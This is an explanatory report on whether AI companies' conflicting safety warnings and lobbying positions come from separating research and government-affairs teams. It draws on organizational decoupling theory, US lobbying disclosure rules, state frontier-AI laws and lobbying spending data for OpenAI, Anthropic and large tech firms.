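# Organizational separation of research, safety and government affairs in AI companies' political conduct

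## Who does research, safety and lobbying inside an AI company

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They employ researchers who study what the models can do and how the models might cause harm. They also employ staff who represent the company to lawmakers and officials. Their work is usually called government affairs or public policy, and OpenAI calls its unit Global Affairs.

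Leaders and staff of AI companies have publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, yet some of the same companies have opposed or helped to weaken laws meant to reduce that risk. For example, OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm, a year after its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One possible explanation is that the people who warn about the risks work separately from the people who lobby, so nobody has to reconcile the warnings with the lobbying. Judging this explanation requires knowing what each group does.

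### What each function produces

Research staff build and improve the models and publish some of what they learn. Safety researchers do technical work to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They write papers, test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and prepare risk assessments that a company may release alongside a new model. They also issue many warnings, some in public and some in internal memos.

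Policy research is in-house study of how AI should be governed or how it affects society. A policy researcher might write a report on job losses, or on how an outside auditor could test a model. Lobbyists work on many of the same topics, so outsiders easily confuse the two jobs. US federal law separates them by purpose. In their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House count research as a lobbying activity if its author prepares it intending it for use in contacts with officials. An economist's two-page brief for a meeting with a senator therefore counts, while a report the same economist writes for general readers does not.

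Government affairs staff meet legislators and their aides, comment on bills, propose amendments, testify or prepare others to testify, and publish policy positions. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda under its Global Affairs heading, on topics ranging from teenagers' use of chatbots to electricity prices. For the most capable models, OpenAI endorses three state safety measures and asks Congress to require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate such models. It also wants the center to track progress toward "recursive self improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. Someone drafting a request like that needs help from researchers, or at least needs to have read their work. OpenAI does not say in the agenda which teams wrote or reviewed it.

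Communications staff write press statements and prepare executives for interviews, so they may work on the wording of both risk warnings and replies to bills. Lawyers read bills for new duties and liability, and they also have reasons to follow what safety teams publish. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Once a statute requires a company to publish a framework for how it handles severe risks, a careless sentence by a safety researcher could become a legal problem.

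The balance between these functions varies considerably by company. Google, Meta and Microsoft had large government affairs departments long before they sold chatbots, and those departments also lobby on antitrust, privacy and tax. OpenAI and Anthropic started with research and added lobbying teams later.

### An imaginary bill

The bill, company and people in the following example are invented. Real companies differ in the steps they take and in who signs off.

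A state senator introduces a bill with two main requirements. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must have an outside auditor test it for dangerous abilities. The developer must also report any serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours.

A contract lobbyist in the state capital spots the bill that afternoon and emails the company's manager for state policy, who works in government affairs. The manager is tracking a few hundred AI bills, most of which get only a line in a spreadsheet. This one could delay a product launch, so the manager writes a one-page summary and sends it to the legal department and the product team.

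Whether a safety researcher also sees the bill may depend only on the government affairs manager's habits and on whether the two have met. If the researcher does see it, the manager's choice of question can affect whether the answer supports the bill. If the manager asks "could we meet a 72-hour deadline?", the researcher will probably explain that confirming an incident can take a week. If the manager asks "would outside testing catch things that our own tests miss?", the researcher might say yes, which would be an argument for the bill. In either case, the company can truthfully report afterward that it consulted its safety team.

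The manager then drafts a memo recommending a position. The usual choices are to support the bill, oppose it, stay neutral, or oppose it unless it is amended, and the manager recommends the last. The head of government affairs and the general counsel approve the memo, and the chief executive also sees it because the bill affects model releases. The head of safety might meet with them to discuss it, get a copy the night before, or learn of the decision only from news reports.

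A company lawyer writes two amendments to a bill. One replaces the outside auditor with a report the company writes about itself, and the other extends the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. Both look reasonable to someone reading for compliance costs. A safety researcher would be more likely to see that the longer deadline weakens the bill modestly, while dropping the auditor defeats most of its purpose. If no researcher reads the amendments, nobody on the company's side may notice the difference. Meanwhile, a trade association that the company belongs to sends the committee considering the bill a much harsher letter, without the company's name on it.

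A company can send either a lobbyist or a researcher to a committee hearing. A researcher brings technical authority but will normally speak from a text that the company's lawyers and communications staff have cleared. Researchers who disagree with the company's position can also write to the committee as private citizens.

An AI company might publish a paper in spring warning that its models are close to being useful to weapon-makers, then ask a legislature in summer to drop outside testing. Outsiders could not tell whether the researchers never heard of the request or the chief executive read and approved both documents.

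### The channels of influence and what each must disclose

Registered lobbying is the best documented channel. According to the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, federal rules define a lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one contact with a covered official, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. Covered officials include members of Congress, their aides and the upper ranks of the executive branch. A company that employs such a person must register within 45 days, unless it expects to spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying.

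Once registered, the company files a report every quarter. It must list the issues and bill numbers it lobbied on, the chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and the names of the lobbyists on its own payroll. It must also disclose any covered government post that a lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. It estimates its lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, including fees to outside firms and the part of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying. The company does not have to disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill.

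The guidance gives the example of a lawyer who spends 25 percent of the time worked for a client on lobbying activities but never contacts an official. That lawyer is not a lobbyist, despite exceeding the 20 percent threshold. By the same reasoning, neither is a safety researcher who spends a quarter of the working week briefing the lobbying team. A registered company must still include the cost of that time in its total, as the Public Affairs Council (2026), a professional association, also notes in its training slides. But it does not report the researcher's name. Similarly, if the chief executive occasionally flies to Washington to lobby, the company includes the plane ticket and part of the executive's salary in the total but does not report the name. The filings are good evidence of how much a company spends and whom it employs to lobby, but they are nearly useless for determining whether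 researchers or the chief executive shaped the message.

Federal lobbying reports miss most lobbying in the states because the federal definition of lobbying excludes contacts with state officials. It also excludes "grassroots" campaigns that urge citizens to contact their representatives. If a company hires one firm to help plan such a campaign as part of a federal lobbying effort and another to place the advertisements, it reports the cost of the planning but not the advertising fees. A company may instead report under the tax code's definition, which includes state and grassroots lobbying, but the published total then combines these with federal lobbying. States keep their own lobbying registers under their own rules.

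Companies and their executives can also seek political influence through elections, which is separate from lobbying. Either can donate to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. A super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. The report lists whether the donor was the company or an executive giving as a private citizen, but it does not settle whether an executive's gift was really a private act.

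Some nonprofits can also spend money on politics, generally without telling the public who their donors are. Critics call this "dark money". A nonprofit's annual tax return shows how much money came in and went out. If the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, so the public usually cannot trace the money any further. The Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance law, estimates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that the AI industry gave more than $180 million to such nonprofits and super PACs before the 2026 midterm elections.

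### Why the states matter

Congress had still passed no general AI law by early December 2026. On November 19, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, complaining that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, responded with a plan for the next Congress that included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. A December 4 Associated Press story, which Broadband Breakfast carried as *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), described the incoming Democratic majority as still arguing for action.

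Until the midterms, party leaders in the House had not agreed that regulating AI was Congress's job. In September, after what NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) called "grim warnings from industry leaders", Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate congressional action.

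The binding rules have come from the states instead. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Illinois modeled its law on the other two. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, he blamed the lack of a federal equivalent on politicians "captive to special interests", according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

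California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual third-party audits and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which became law the next year, relies mainly on disclosure by the developers themselves. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions.

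None of this proves bad faith. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A person can believe that AI might kill millions of people and still think a particular bill is badly written. A company's opposition to a bill is puzzling only when its stated objections do not fit the risks its own staff describe.

State laws also matter because many companies want federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for it by May 2026, according to policy analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The companies argue that a patchwork of state rules slows development. President Trump had tried to halt state AI regulation by executive order in December 2025. Five months later, K&L Gates' *How AI Governance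 Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) judged the execution of that strategy incomplete, and in June ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating more. That same month, a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

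OpenAI's agenda endorses California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but it also supports preempting state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. These positions are consistent if the federal framework is at least as strict as the laws it replaces. If the framework is weaker, the agenda amounts to a request for less regulation. Government affairs staff would be the ones pressing for one version or the other in meetings over the text of a bill.

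## What organizational decoupling means and what it would predict

Organizational decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organization professes and what it does, which the organization maintains by putting the two in separate units or procedures. Organization theorists have studied such gaps since the 1970s, mostly in schools, local governments and large corporations. At an AI company, a lobbyist who presses for a weaker AI law may be following the chief executive's instructions, or may be doing what lobbyists for large companies usually do, without having read much of what the company's researchers publish.

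### Where the idea comes from

Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed in *Institutionalized Organizations* that much of an organization's formal structure, such as its departments, rules and official goals, exists for outsiders. People have strong expectations about what a proper hospital, university or company contains, and an organization that meets them gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not a new department improves anything. Meyer and Rowan call this kind of structure ceremonial. Earlier theorists had assumed that organizations set up formal structure to coordinate work, but researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding people who broke the rules and got the work done some other way.

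Ceremony can interfere with an organization's work, and different outsiders can expect incompatible things of it. According to Meyer and Rowan, managers tend to respond by handing work to professionals without checking it closely, stating goals vaguely, and avoiding collecting data on results. Inspecting everything and bringing it into line would put the organization's inconsistencies on record. In one of their examples, hospitals define their job as treating patients and try to ignore information on cure rates.

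Besides hiding failure, this arrangement reduces fights between units, since they do not have to agree, and lets the organization win support from a wider range of outsiders. Researchers who worry about catastrophe may prefer an AI company with a well-known safety team, while investors may care more about whether a bill will delay the next model. The company can please both groups as long as its safety team and lobbyists do not have to agree on a text.

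Weick (1976), in *Educational organizations as loosely coupled systems*, made the more modest claim that the parts of an organization often have only loose ties to each other. Schools were the main example. A school board might adopt a reading policy that changes little in any classroom. Loose coupling does not require a contradiction between words and deeds, and nobody needs to benefit from it. If a safety team and a lobbying team hardly ever meet but happen to want the same law, they are loosely coupled but not inconsistent.

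Nils Brunsson's work fits lobbying best because it concerns organizations whose audiences want contradictory things. Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, distinguishes between an organization's talk, decisions and products, and argues that the organization can use each to satisfy a different group. His later book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), is about how conflict between ideology and action can help an organization survive.

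The article's best example is a Swedish local government that Brunsson calls Runtown. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked 44 possible investments and put a new school first. During the campaign, they said the town would build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they moved it to second from last. The next budget included four projects but not the school, and the town carried out only one of them, a new town hall, the following year.

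Brunsson describes four ways an organization can keep such contradictions apart. It can separate them in time, as Runtown did around the election, or by issue, for example by quarreling over taxes and uniting over city planning. It can behave differently toward different audiences, as Swedish local governments did when they negotiated with industrial companies in closed committees and argued with each other in front of voters. It can also assign talk and action to different subunits.

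The same people may act in different subunits of an organization. Some Runtown politicians voted for a decision in the town's government and against it in the council, because they thought the council was the place to display conflict. So evidence that an AI company has decoupled its warnings from its lobbying would not show that different people chose each.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. A company has a policy-practice gap if it publishes a safety framework but skips the tests the framework requires. It has a means-ends gap if it runs every test but the tests do little to prevent harm. Bromley and Powell think the means-ends gap has become more common and more consequential. They expect it to make organizations more complex, keep them in constant reform and draw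 resources away from their core goals. An AI company would have a means-ends gap if it answered criticism of its lobbying by setting up a joint committee of researchers and lobbyists that met every month but left the company's letters to legislators unchanged.

### Division of labor, deceit and disagreement

In large companies, the people who study a risk are usually not the people who talk to legislators. This is an ordinary division of labor as long as someone compares what the two groups produce and can change either. A carmaker's crash-test engineers do not write its letters to regulators, but an engineer can check the letter and a vice president can settle any conflict. Decoupling requires a lasting discrepancy between what the two groups produce, and their separation must help it last.

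Deceit requires someone who knows a statement is misleading and wants others to believe it. Meyer and Rowan call staff's confidence that everyone is doing their job properly "in no way fraudulent". A safety researcher can write an honest warning, and a lobbyist can honestly think a bill is badly drafted, while the company as a whole leaves the public with a false impression of what it wants. If an executive notices the false impression and finds it convenient, decoupling has become a means of deceit. A company's position on one bill is rarely enough to show whether this has happened. Christensen's *Timely hypocrisy* lists deferment and evasion as separate modes of hypocrisy, and a company that favors regulation in principle but opposes a particular bill could be doing either.

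In an honest internal disagreement, people argue, someone with authority decides, and the losers know they lost. A researcher's warning may then conflict with the company's letter even though the company never claimed to share the researcher's view. A chief executive's signature on a warning therefore matters more here than a researcher's paper, because it is much closer to a statement by the company.

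### Evidence from other industries

In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) asked why companies fail to carry out policies they have adopted. They studied 17 multinationals in seven industries, all of which had policies on corporate social responsibility, meaning social and environmental commitments beyond what the law requires. They grouped the companies into sets of two or three that matched in industry and size but differed in how fully they had carried out those policies. Between late 2005 and early 2007, they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners and regulators.

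They scored each company from 0 to 1 on four conditions:

- how easily companies in its industry could hide what they did
- how far outsiders agreed about what they wanted from such companies
- whether managers saw social responsibility as an opportunity or mainly as a way to reduce risk
- how far managers agreed with one another

They then searched for combinations of conditions that reliably accompanied a failure to implement.

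Three companies were faking it. Outsiders could not easily see what these companies did, and managers thought of social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. In all three, the unit responsible for it belonged to communications or corporate relations. Three others were muddling through. Outsiders wanted conflicting things from them, managers disagreed, and headquarters left much of the implementation to regions or business units. A campaigner who had visited one of these companies' Chinese factories thought even its headquarters staff did not know enough about conditions there.

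Managers disagreed with one another in both groups, so disagreement between an AI company's safety researchers and lobbyists does not alone show whether anyone intends the gap. At one company in the faking group, a compliance executive wanted colleagues to do more about safety and the environment but could not get them to, because the company looked only at the financial bottom line. An AI company could likewise have a sincere safety team and leaders who are faking. Managers can also agree and still do little, as at a mining or oil company that the study calls Resource, where they shared a narrow view of their responsibilities.

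Where the responsible unit sat was a better indicator, but still a weak one, because each group had only three companies. The two combinations account for only about 58 percent of the decoupling in the sample, by the method's own measure. Crilly and colleagues also say they would need data over time to establish causation. The study does not measure lobbying.

AI companies seem to meet the main external condition for each pattern. Federal lobbying reports leave out a company's position on a bill, so the company can easily hide it unless its letters become public. Outsiders also want conflicting things from AI companies, which could leave well-meaning managers improvising.

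Shaffer and Hillman (2000), in *The development of business-government strategies by diversified firms*, studied political strategy through case studies of corporations with several business units. They found that units disagreed about which policies the company should advocate, how to share the costs and benefits of complying with a policy, and who should represent the company, for example whether a unit could speak to government for itself or had to leave that to the corporate office. The structures used to resolve these conflicts varied with how diversified the companies were. Google and Microsoft, which sell many kinds of products, might therefore settle their positions differently from OpenAI or Anthropic.

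The comparison with safety teams is imperfect because a safety team, unlike a business unit, usually cannot point to revenue it would lose under a bill. It has to rely instead on expertise, on access to the chief executive, or on the threat that its members will quit.

Lobbyists can also carry information from government into the company. *Buffer or Bridge* (Meznar and Nigh, 1995) divides the work of public affairs units, which handle relations with government and society, into buffering and bridging. *Public affairs perceptions and practices* (Johnson and Meznar, 2005) describes bridging as bringing the company into line with society's changing expectations, and buffering as setting or changing the terms that society imposes. An AI company's lobbyists are buffering when they try to remove an audit requirement from a bill, and bridging when they tell the safety team that legislators will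 soon expect audits and ask it to prepare.

In Meznar and Nigh's data on 110 large, publicly held US corporations, companies in more uncertain environments did more buffering and more bridging. More powerful companies did more buffering, which suggests that AI companies may buffer more as they grow. Bridging was more common where top managers had what Meznar and Nigh call an institution-oriented philosophy. This slightly supports a top-down explanation, in which public affairs units take their approach from top managers. But the result is a correlation, and companies whose leaders care about social expectations might differ from others in many ways.

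In 2003, Johnson and Meznar went back to 74 of the same companies and asked how actively they used six political tactics. The companies were most active in working through trade associations, which averaged 4.25 on a scale of 1 to 5 and had also ranked first ten years earlier. Looking only at who signed a company's own letters will therefore miss some of its lobbying.

### The separation explanation in four premises

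The separation explanation, that warnings and lobbying conflict because units working apart produce them, has four premises:

1. Different people, with different backgrounds and incentives, do the lobbying.
2. They settle positions without researchers having a real say.
3. Researchers would have chosen differently.
4. The leaders who voice the risks did not choose the lobbying line themselves.

The easiest premise to check is that a company's lobbyists are not the people who do its research and safety work, since job histories and lobbying reports contain most of the evidence. This premise also proves the least, because lobbying is a separate job at nearly every large company. The separation matters mainly because the two groups have different incentives. A lobbyist whose boss counts defeated bills as successes will read a new bill differently from a researcher whose colleagues care about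 preventing accidents.

Researchers have a real say if they see a proposed position before it is final, can comment on all of it, and sometimes change it. Attending meetings or answering one narrow question about a deadline is not enough. If nobody at a company can name a position that changed because a researcher objected, its researchers probably do not have a real say.

It is harder to establish whether researchers would have chosen differently, because they did not make the decision. Those who sign open letters or resign are probably the ones who disagree most, while colleagues who agree with the company have little reason to say so. Many researchers also own shares in their employer, and some may dislike a clumsy bill as much as lobbyists do. If most of a company's safety researchers would have approved the company's letter, keeping them away from it made no difference.

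The explanation depends most heavily on the claim that leaders did not choose the lobbying position. Suppose this claim is false and the other three premises are true. A chief executive warns of catastrophe, then tells the lobbyists to oppose an audit requirement without any researcher hearing about it. Researchers might have talked the chief executive out of it if they had been in the meeting, so separation could still be one cause of the company's opposition. But separation would not explain how the company came to hold two conflicting positions, because the chief executive held both.

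Leaders can be involved to different degrees. A chief executive might dictate a position, approve a memo after skimming it, or learn about the position from the press. A general instruction, such as "don't let anything delay the next launch", is the hardest case to classify, because the chief executive sets an aim that makes a position likely without choosing the position. Lobbyists who follow that instruction may oppose a bill that the chief executive has never heard of.

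### What the rival explanations predict

According to the top-down explanation, the same senior executives choose both the warnings and the lobbying positions. They might sincerely believe that AI is extremely dangerous, that rival companies are more reckless, and that a law slowing down the more careful company would make things worse. Or they might find both warning and lobbying useful, because warnings attract staff and attention and lobbying protects revenue. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* describes "reverse coupling", in which an organization's actions counteract, and so compensate for, its managers' ambitious talk. An example would be a company that lobbied harder against regulation because its warnings had made regulation more likely.

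In a mixed case, separation produces the inconsistency from day to day, but leaders keep the units apart because it is useful to them. They hire experienced lobbyists, give them a general aim without dictating each letter, and never ask the safety team to review the results. The safety team keeps its credibility, the lobbyists avoid an argument over every bill, and the chief executive can truthfully claim not to have seen a particular amendment.

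| Evidence | Separation | Top-down | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs letters about bills | Government affairs staff, who chose the position | A leader who also warns of the risks, or staff acting on that leader's orders | Government affairs staff, following a general aim set by leaders |
| Who is surprised when a letter becomes public | Leaders and researchers | Perhaps researchers, but not leaders | Researchers, and perhaps leaders, but only about the details |
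| What happens after a reorganization gives researchers a say | Positions change under the same leaders | Leaders overrule the researchers, and positions stay the same | Leaders bypass the new process or let it lapse |

A signature is better evidence against separation than for it. If a chief executive signs both a warning about extinction and a letter opposing a safety bill, it is hard to argue that the two came from units that never spoke. A letter signed by the head of government affairs is only weak evidence of separation, because signing such letters is part of that job even when the chief executive decided the wording.

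Surprise among researchers is also weak evidence, since all three accounts allow for it. A researcher who learns about the company's position from the news has good evidence of having had no say in it, but no evidence about whether the chief executive approved it. Surprise among leaders is much more informative but easy to fake, so emails and meeting notes from before the letter became public are better evidence than anything an executive says afterward. A chief executive might be genuinely surprised by one letter, but if similar letters keep appearing and the procedure stays the same, the chief executive has in effect accepted them.

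A reorganization would be the best test if companies reorganized at random, but a chief executive who has already decided to support more regulation may move the lobbyists under the head of safety as part of that decision. The company's positions would then change after the reorganization but not because of it. A merger of teams to save money would be a better test, because the motive has nothing to do with policy. A change of chief executive that left the teams as they were would also be a better test, and a quick shift in positions afterward would make the top-down explanation look stronger.

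Both tests need time. Capital, a bank in the study by Crilly and colleagues, seemed to have the right conditions for carrying out its policies but had a mediocre record when they interviewed its managers. It had adopted the policies only in 2004, after the other companies, and later ratings suggested it was improving. A lobbying team might take just as long to change its habits, so finding the same positions six months after a reorganization would not refute the separation explanation.

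If state lobbying teams act independently, some of them should support provisions that others oppose, much as regional managers at one of the muddling companies interpreted the same policy differently. Uniform opposition to outside audits in ten states would suggest a common instruction, though less strongly if all ten teams had copied the same trade association's template.

### Why a reversal after staff protest fits both explanations

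Suppose a company sends a letter opposing a safety bill, its researchers find out and protest, and a week later the company withdraws its opposition. On the separation explanation, leaders learned from the protest what their lobbyists had done, found that it conflicted with their own views, and corrected it. On the top-down explanation, leaders had approved the letter from the start and backed down because they feared resignations or bad press. Outsiders would see the same events in either case, including any apology from the chief executive.

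Suppose, for illustration, that leaders would withdraw a letter after a protest 60 percent of the time if they had not known about it, and 50 percent of the time if they had approved it. A single reversal would then shift the odds toward separation by a factor of only 1.2, so someone who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely would end up about 55 percent confident in separation.

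A reversal shows that researchers can change a public position by protesting after the fact, but this is different from having a real say beforehand. If they had seen the draft, they might not have needed to protest.

How the company handles the next bill is more informative. Leaders who had honestly not known would have a reason to make sure a researcher sees the next letter before it goes out. Leaders who were only limiting the damage could leave the procedure unchanged and let a trade association make the same argument. In the mixed case, they might add a researcher to the approval list but send the drafts too late for comments to matter.

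## How lobbying spending and teams have grown since 2023

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a registered in-house federal lobbyist before October 2023. In the first half of 2026, they together spent almost $1 million a month on federal lobbying. This growth allows a rough test of the separation explanation. If large lobbying teams that work apart from researchers cause a company's warnings and lobbying to conflict, such conflicts should have been rare before the teams existed.

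### Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 (last quarter only) | $210,000 (outside firms only) |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | $2.99 million | $3.13 million |
| January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | $3.53 million |

OpenAI's registration took effect on October 3, 2023. Anthropic relied on outside firms that year. The $210,000 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Anthropic's own registration took effect on March 19, 2024, according to a later filing (Anthropic, 2026).

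Anthropic's totals for 2024 and 2025 are sums of its quarterly reports, which LegiList reproduces. The fullest quarterly series for OpenAI is on Ithildin, an unsigned website that would be weak evidence by itself, but other sources match its figures. Its total for 2023 to 2025 is $5.01 million, the same as the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, gives. Its figure for the third quarter of 2024 is $430,000, which Axios (2024) also reported.

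The 2026 figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the Financial Times, as summarized in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, and both are consistent with other reports. Anthropic reported $1.56 million for the first quarter and $1.97 million for the second, a total of $3.53 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Subtracting OpenAI's second-quarter spending of $1.2 million from its first-half total leaves $1.02 million for the first quarter, in line with the rounded $1 million in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

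Growth rates depend heavily on which quarters are compared. Anthropic's reported spending rose 333 percent between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, from $360,000 to $1.56 million. Axios calculated 344 percent because it used the rounded figure of $1.6 million. Anthropic's second-quarter spending grew only 114 percent year over year, because it had already reached $920,000 in the second quarter of 2025. OpenAI's first-quarter spending grew about 82 percent, from $560,000 to $1.02 million.

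Both companies spent slightly less on lobbying at the end of 2025 than in the summer, then set records in each of the next two quarters.

### Why published totals disagree

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 analysis by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier.

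The $7.5 million is probably too high to compare with the table. If it was 23 percent above the second quarter, POGO counted about $6.1 million for that quarter, but the three companies' own reports for it add up to only $4.42 million. POGO most likely added what outside lobbying firms reported earning from the companies. A company's own total is supposed to include those fees already, so this would count them twice. If the companies' own reports also grew by 23 percent, the three spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

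Older totals for Anthropic seem to have the same problem. Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying and legislation, put the company's cumulative spending at $4.94 million by the third quarter of 2025, but Anthropic's own reports up to then add up to $3.01 million. Adding the $1.02 million that three outside firms had earned gives $4.03 million. The remaining $910,000 is exactly what Anthropic first reported for the second quarter of 2025, before it filed an amended report for $920,000, so Legis1 apparently counted that quarter twice as well. The Washington Examiner gave a total of just over $5.1 million for 2023 to 2025, which would be about $4.1 million without the double counting.

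None of this changes the trend, because Anthropic's spending rose more than fourfold from 2024 to 2025 in its own reports alone. But comparing one year's figure from a company's reports with the next year's figure from a watchdog could suggest an increase that didn't occur.

### Comparison with Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia

Google, Microsoft and Meta still spend more than Anthropic or OpenAI, but Anthropic has overtaken Nvidia. These are the six companies' reported totals, in millions of dollars, for three quarters:

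| Company | July to September 2025 | October to December 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.5 | 5.99 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.57 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.69 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.20 |

The figures for the first four companies come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except Nvidia's latest, which is from Stan. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. That is slightly more than it spent a year earlier.

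The gap between Meta's and Anthropic's lobbying spending has narrowed quickly. Axios (2025) put Meta's spending at $8 million in the first quarter of 2025, 22 times Anthropic's. By the second quarter of 2026, Meta was spending three times as much as Anthropic.

Meta's total is a poor measure of its AI lobbying, though, because it also lobbies on privacy, encryption and children's safety online. Companies do not have to divide their spending by issue. A company could move half its lobbyists from tax to AI without changing its total.

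*Generative Influence*, a report from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. The report counts anyone who worked on an AI issue at least once in the year. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

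### In-house lobbyists and outside firms

The companies employ few lobbyists of their own. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists four, as many as Legis1 counted a quarter earlier. The company hired more in early 2026, including people from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026).

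OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, reported that OpenAI had three lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Since OpenAI still had only four in-house lobbyists at the end of 2025, most of the 18 presumably worked for outside firms.

Anthropic had no in-house lobbyists in 2023 and registered its first in 2024. It had four in the third quarter of 2025, by Legis1's count, and seven in the first quarter of 2026, three of them new. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the same seven.

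Both companies also hire outside firms, often law firms or small consultancies that lobby for many clients:

| Year | Firms known to have started work for OpenAI | Firms known to have started work for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Start dates unclear | Aquia Group (March) |
| 2024 | Miller Strategies (November) | Start dates unclear |
| 2025 | None known | Continental Strategy (May), Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid (December) |
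| 2026 | None known | Avenue Solutions (January) |

The table leaves out several firms whose start dates are unclear. Akin Gump and Hogan Lovells have registered to lobby for OpenAI, and Ithildin also lists DLA Piper. The Anthropic firms left out are Tower 19, Ballard Partners and Fierce Government Relations. That makes at least four firms for OpenAI and seven for Anthropic over the whole period, though not necessarily at the same time. In 2026, Miller Strategies had the most lobbying business from OpenAI, and Ballard Partners was Anthropic's most prominent outside firm, according to a Financial Times article that Al Bayan (2026) carried in Arabic.

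Google and Meta have far larger teams when lobbyists at outside firms are counted. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 88 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 and Meta had 86, according to *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics. Together with Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, they had 307. Thirty of the 307 worked for firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

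Hiring outside firms adds another kind of separation. In-house lobbyists can talk to safety researchers in person or read the company's internal messages, while a contract lobbyist with a dozen other clients usually knows only what the government affairs staff pass on. But one safety researcher could brief four or seven in-house lobbyists in an afternoon, so team size alone does not explain why researchers would be left out.

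### What the companies lobby on

OpenAI's early lobbying dealt directly with AI risk. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* links one lobbyist's work for the company to bills including the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024 and the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Later filings are less informative. For the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI named no bills and listed only broad topics: artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. Its lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments.

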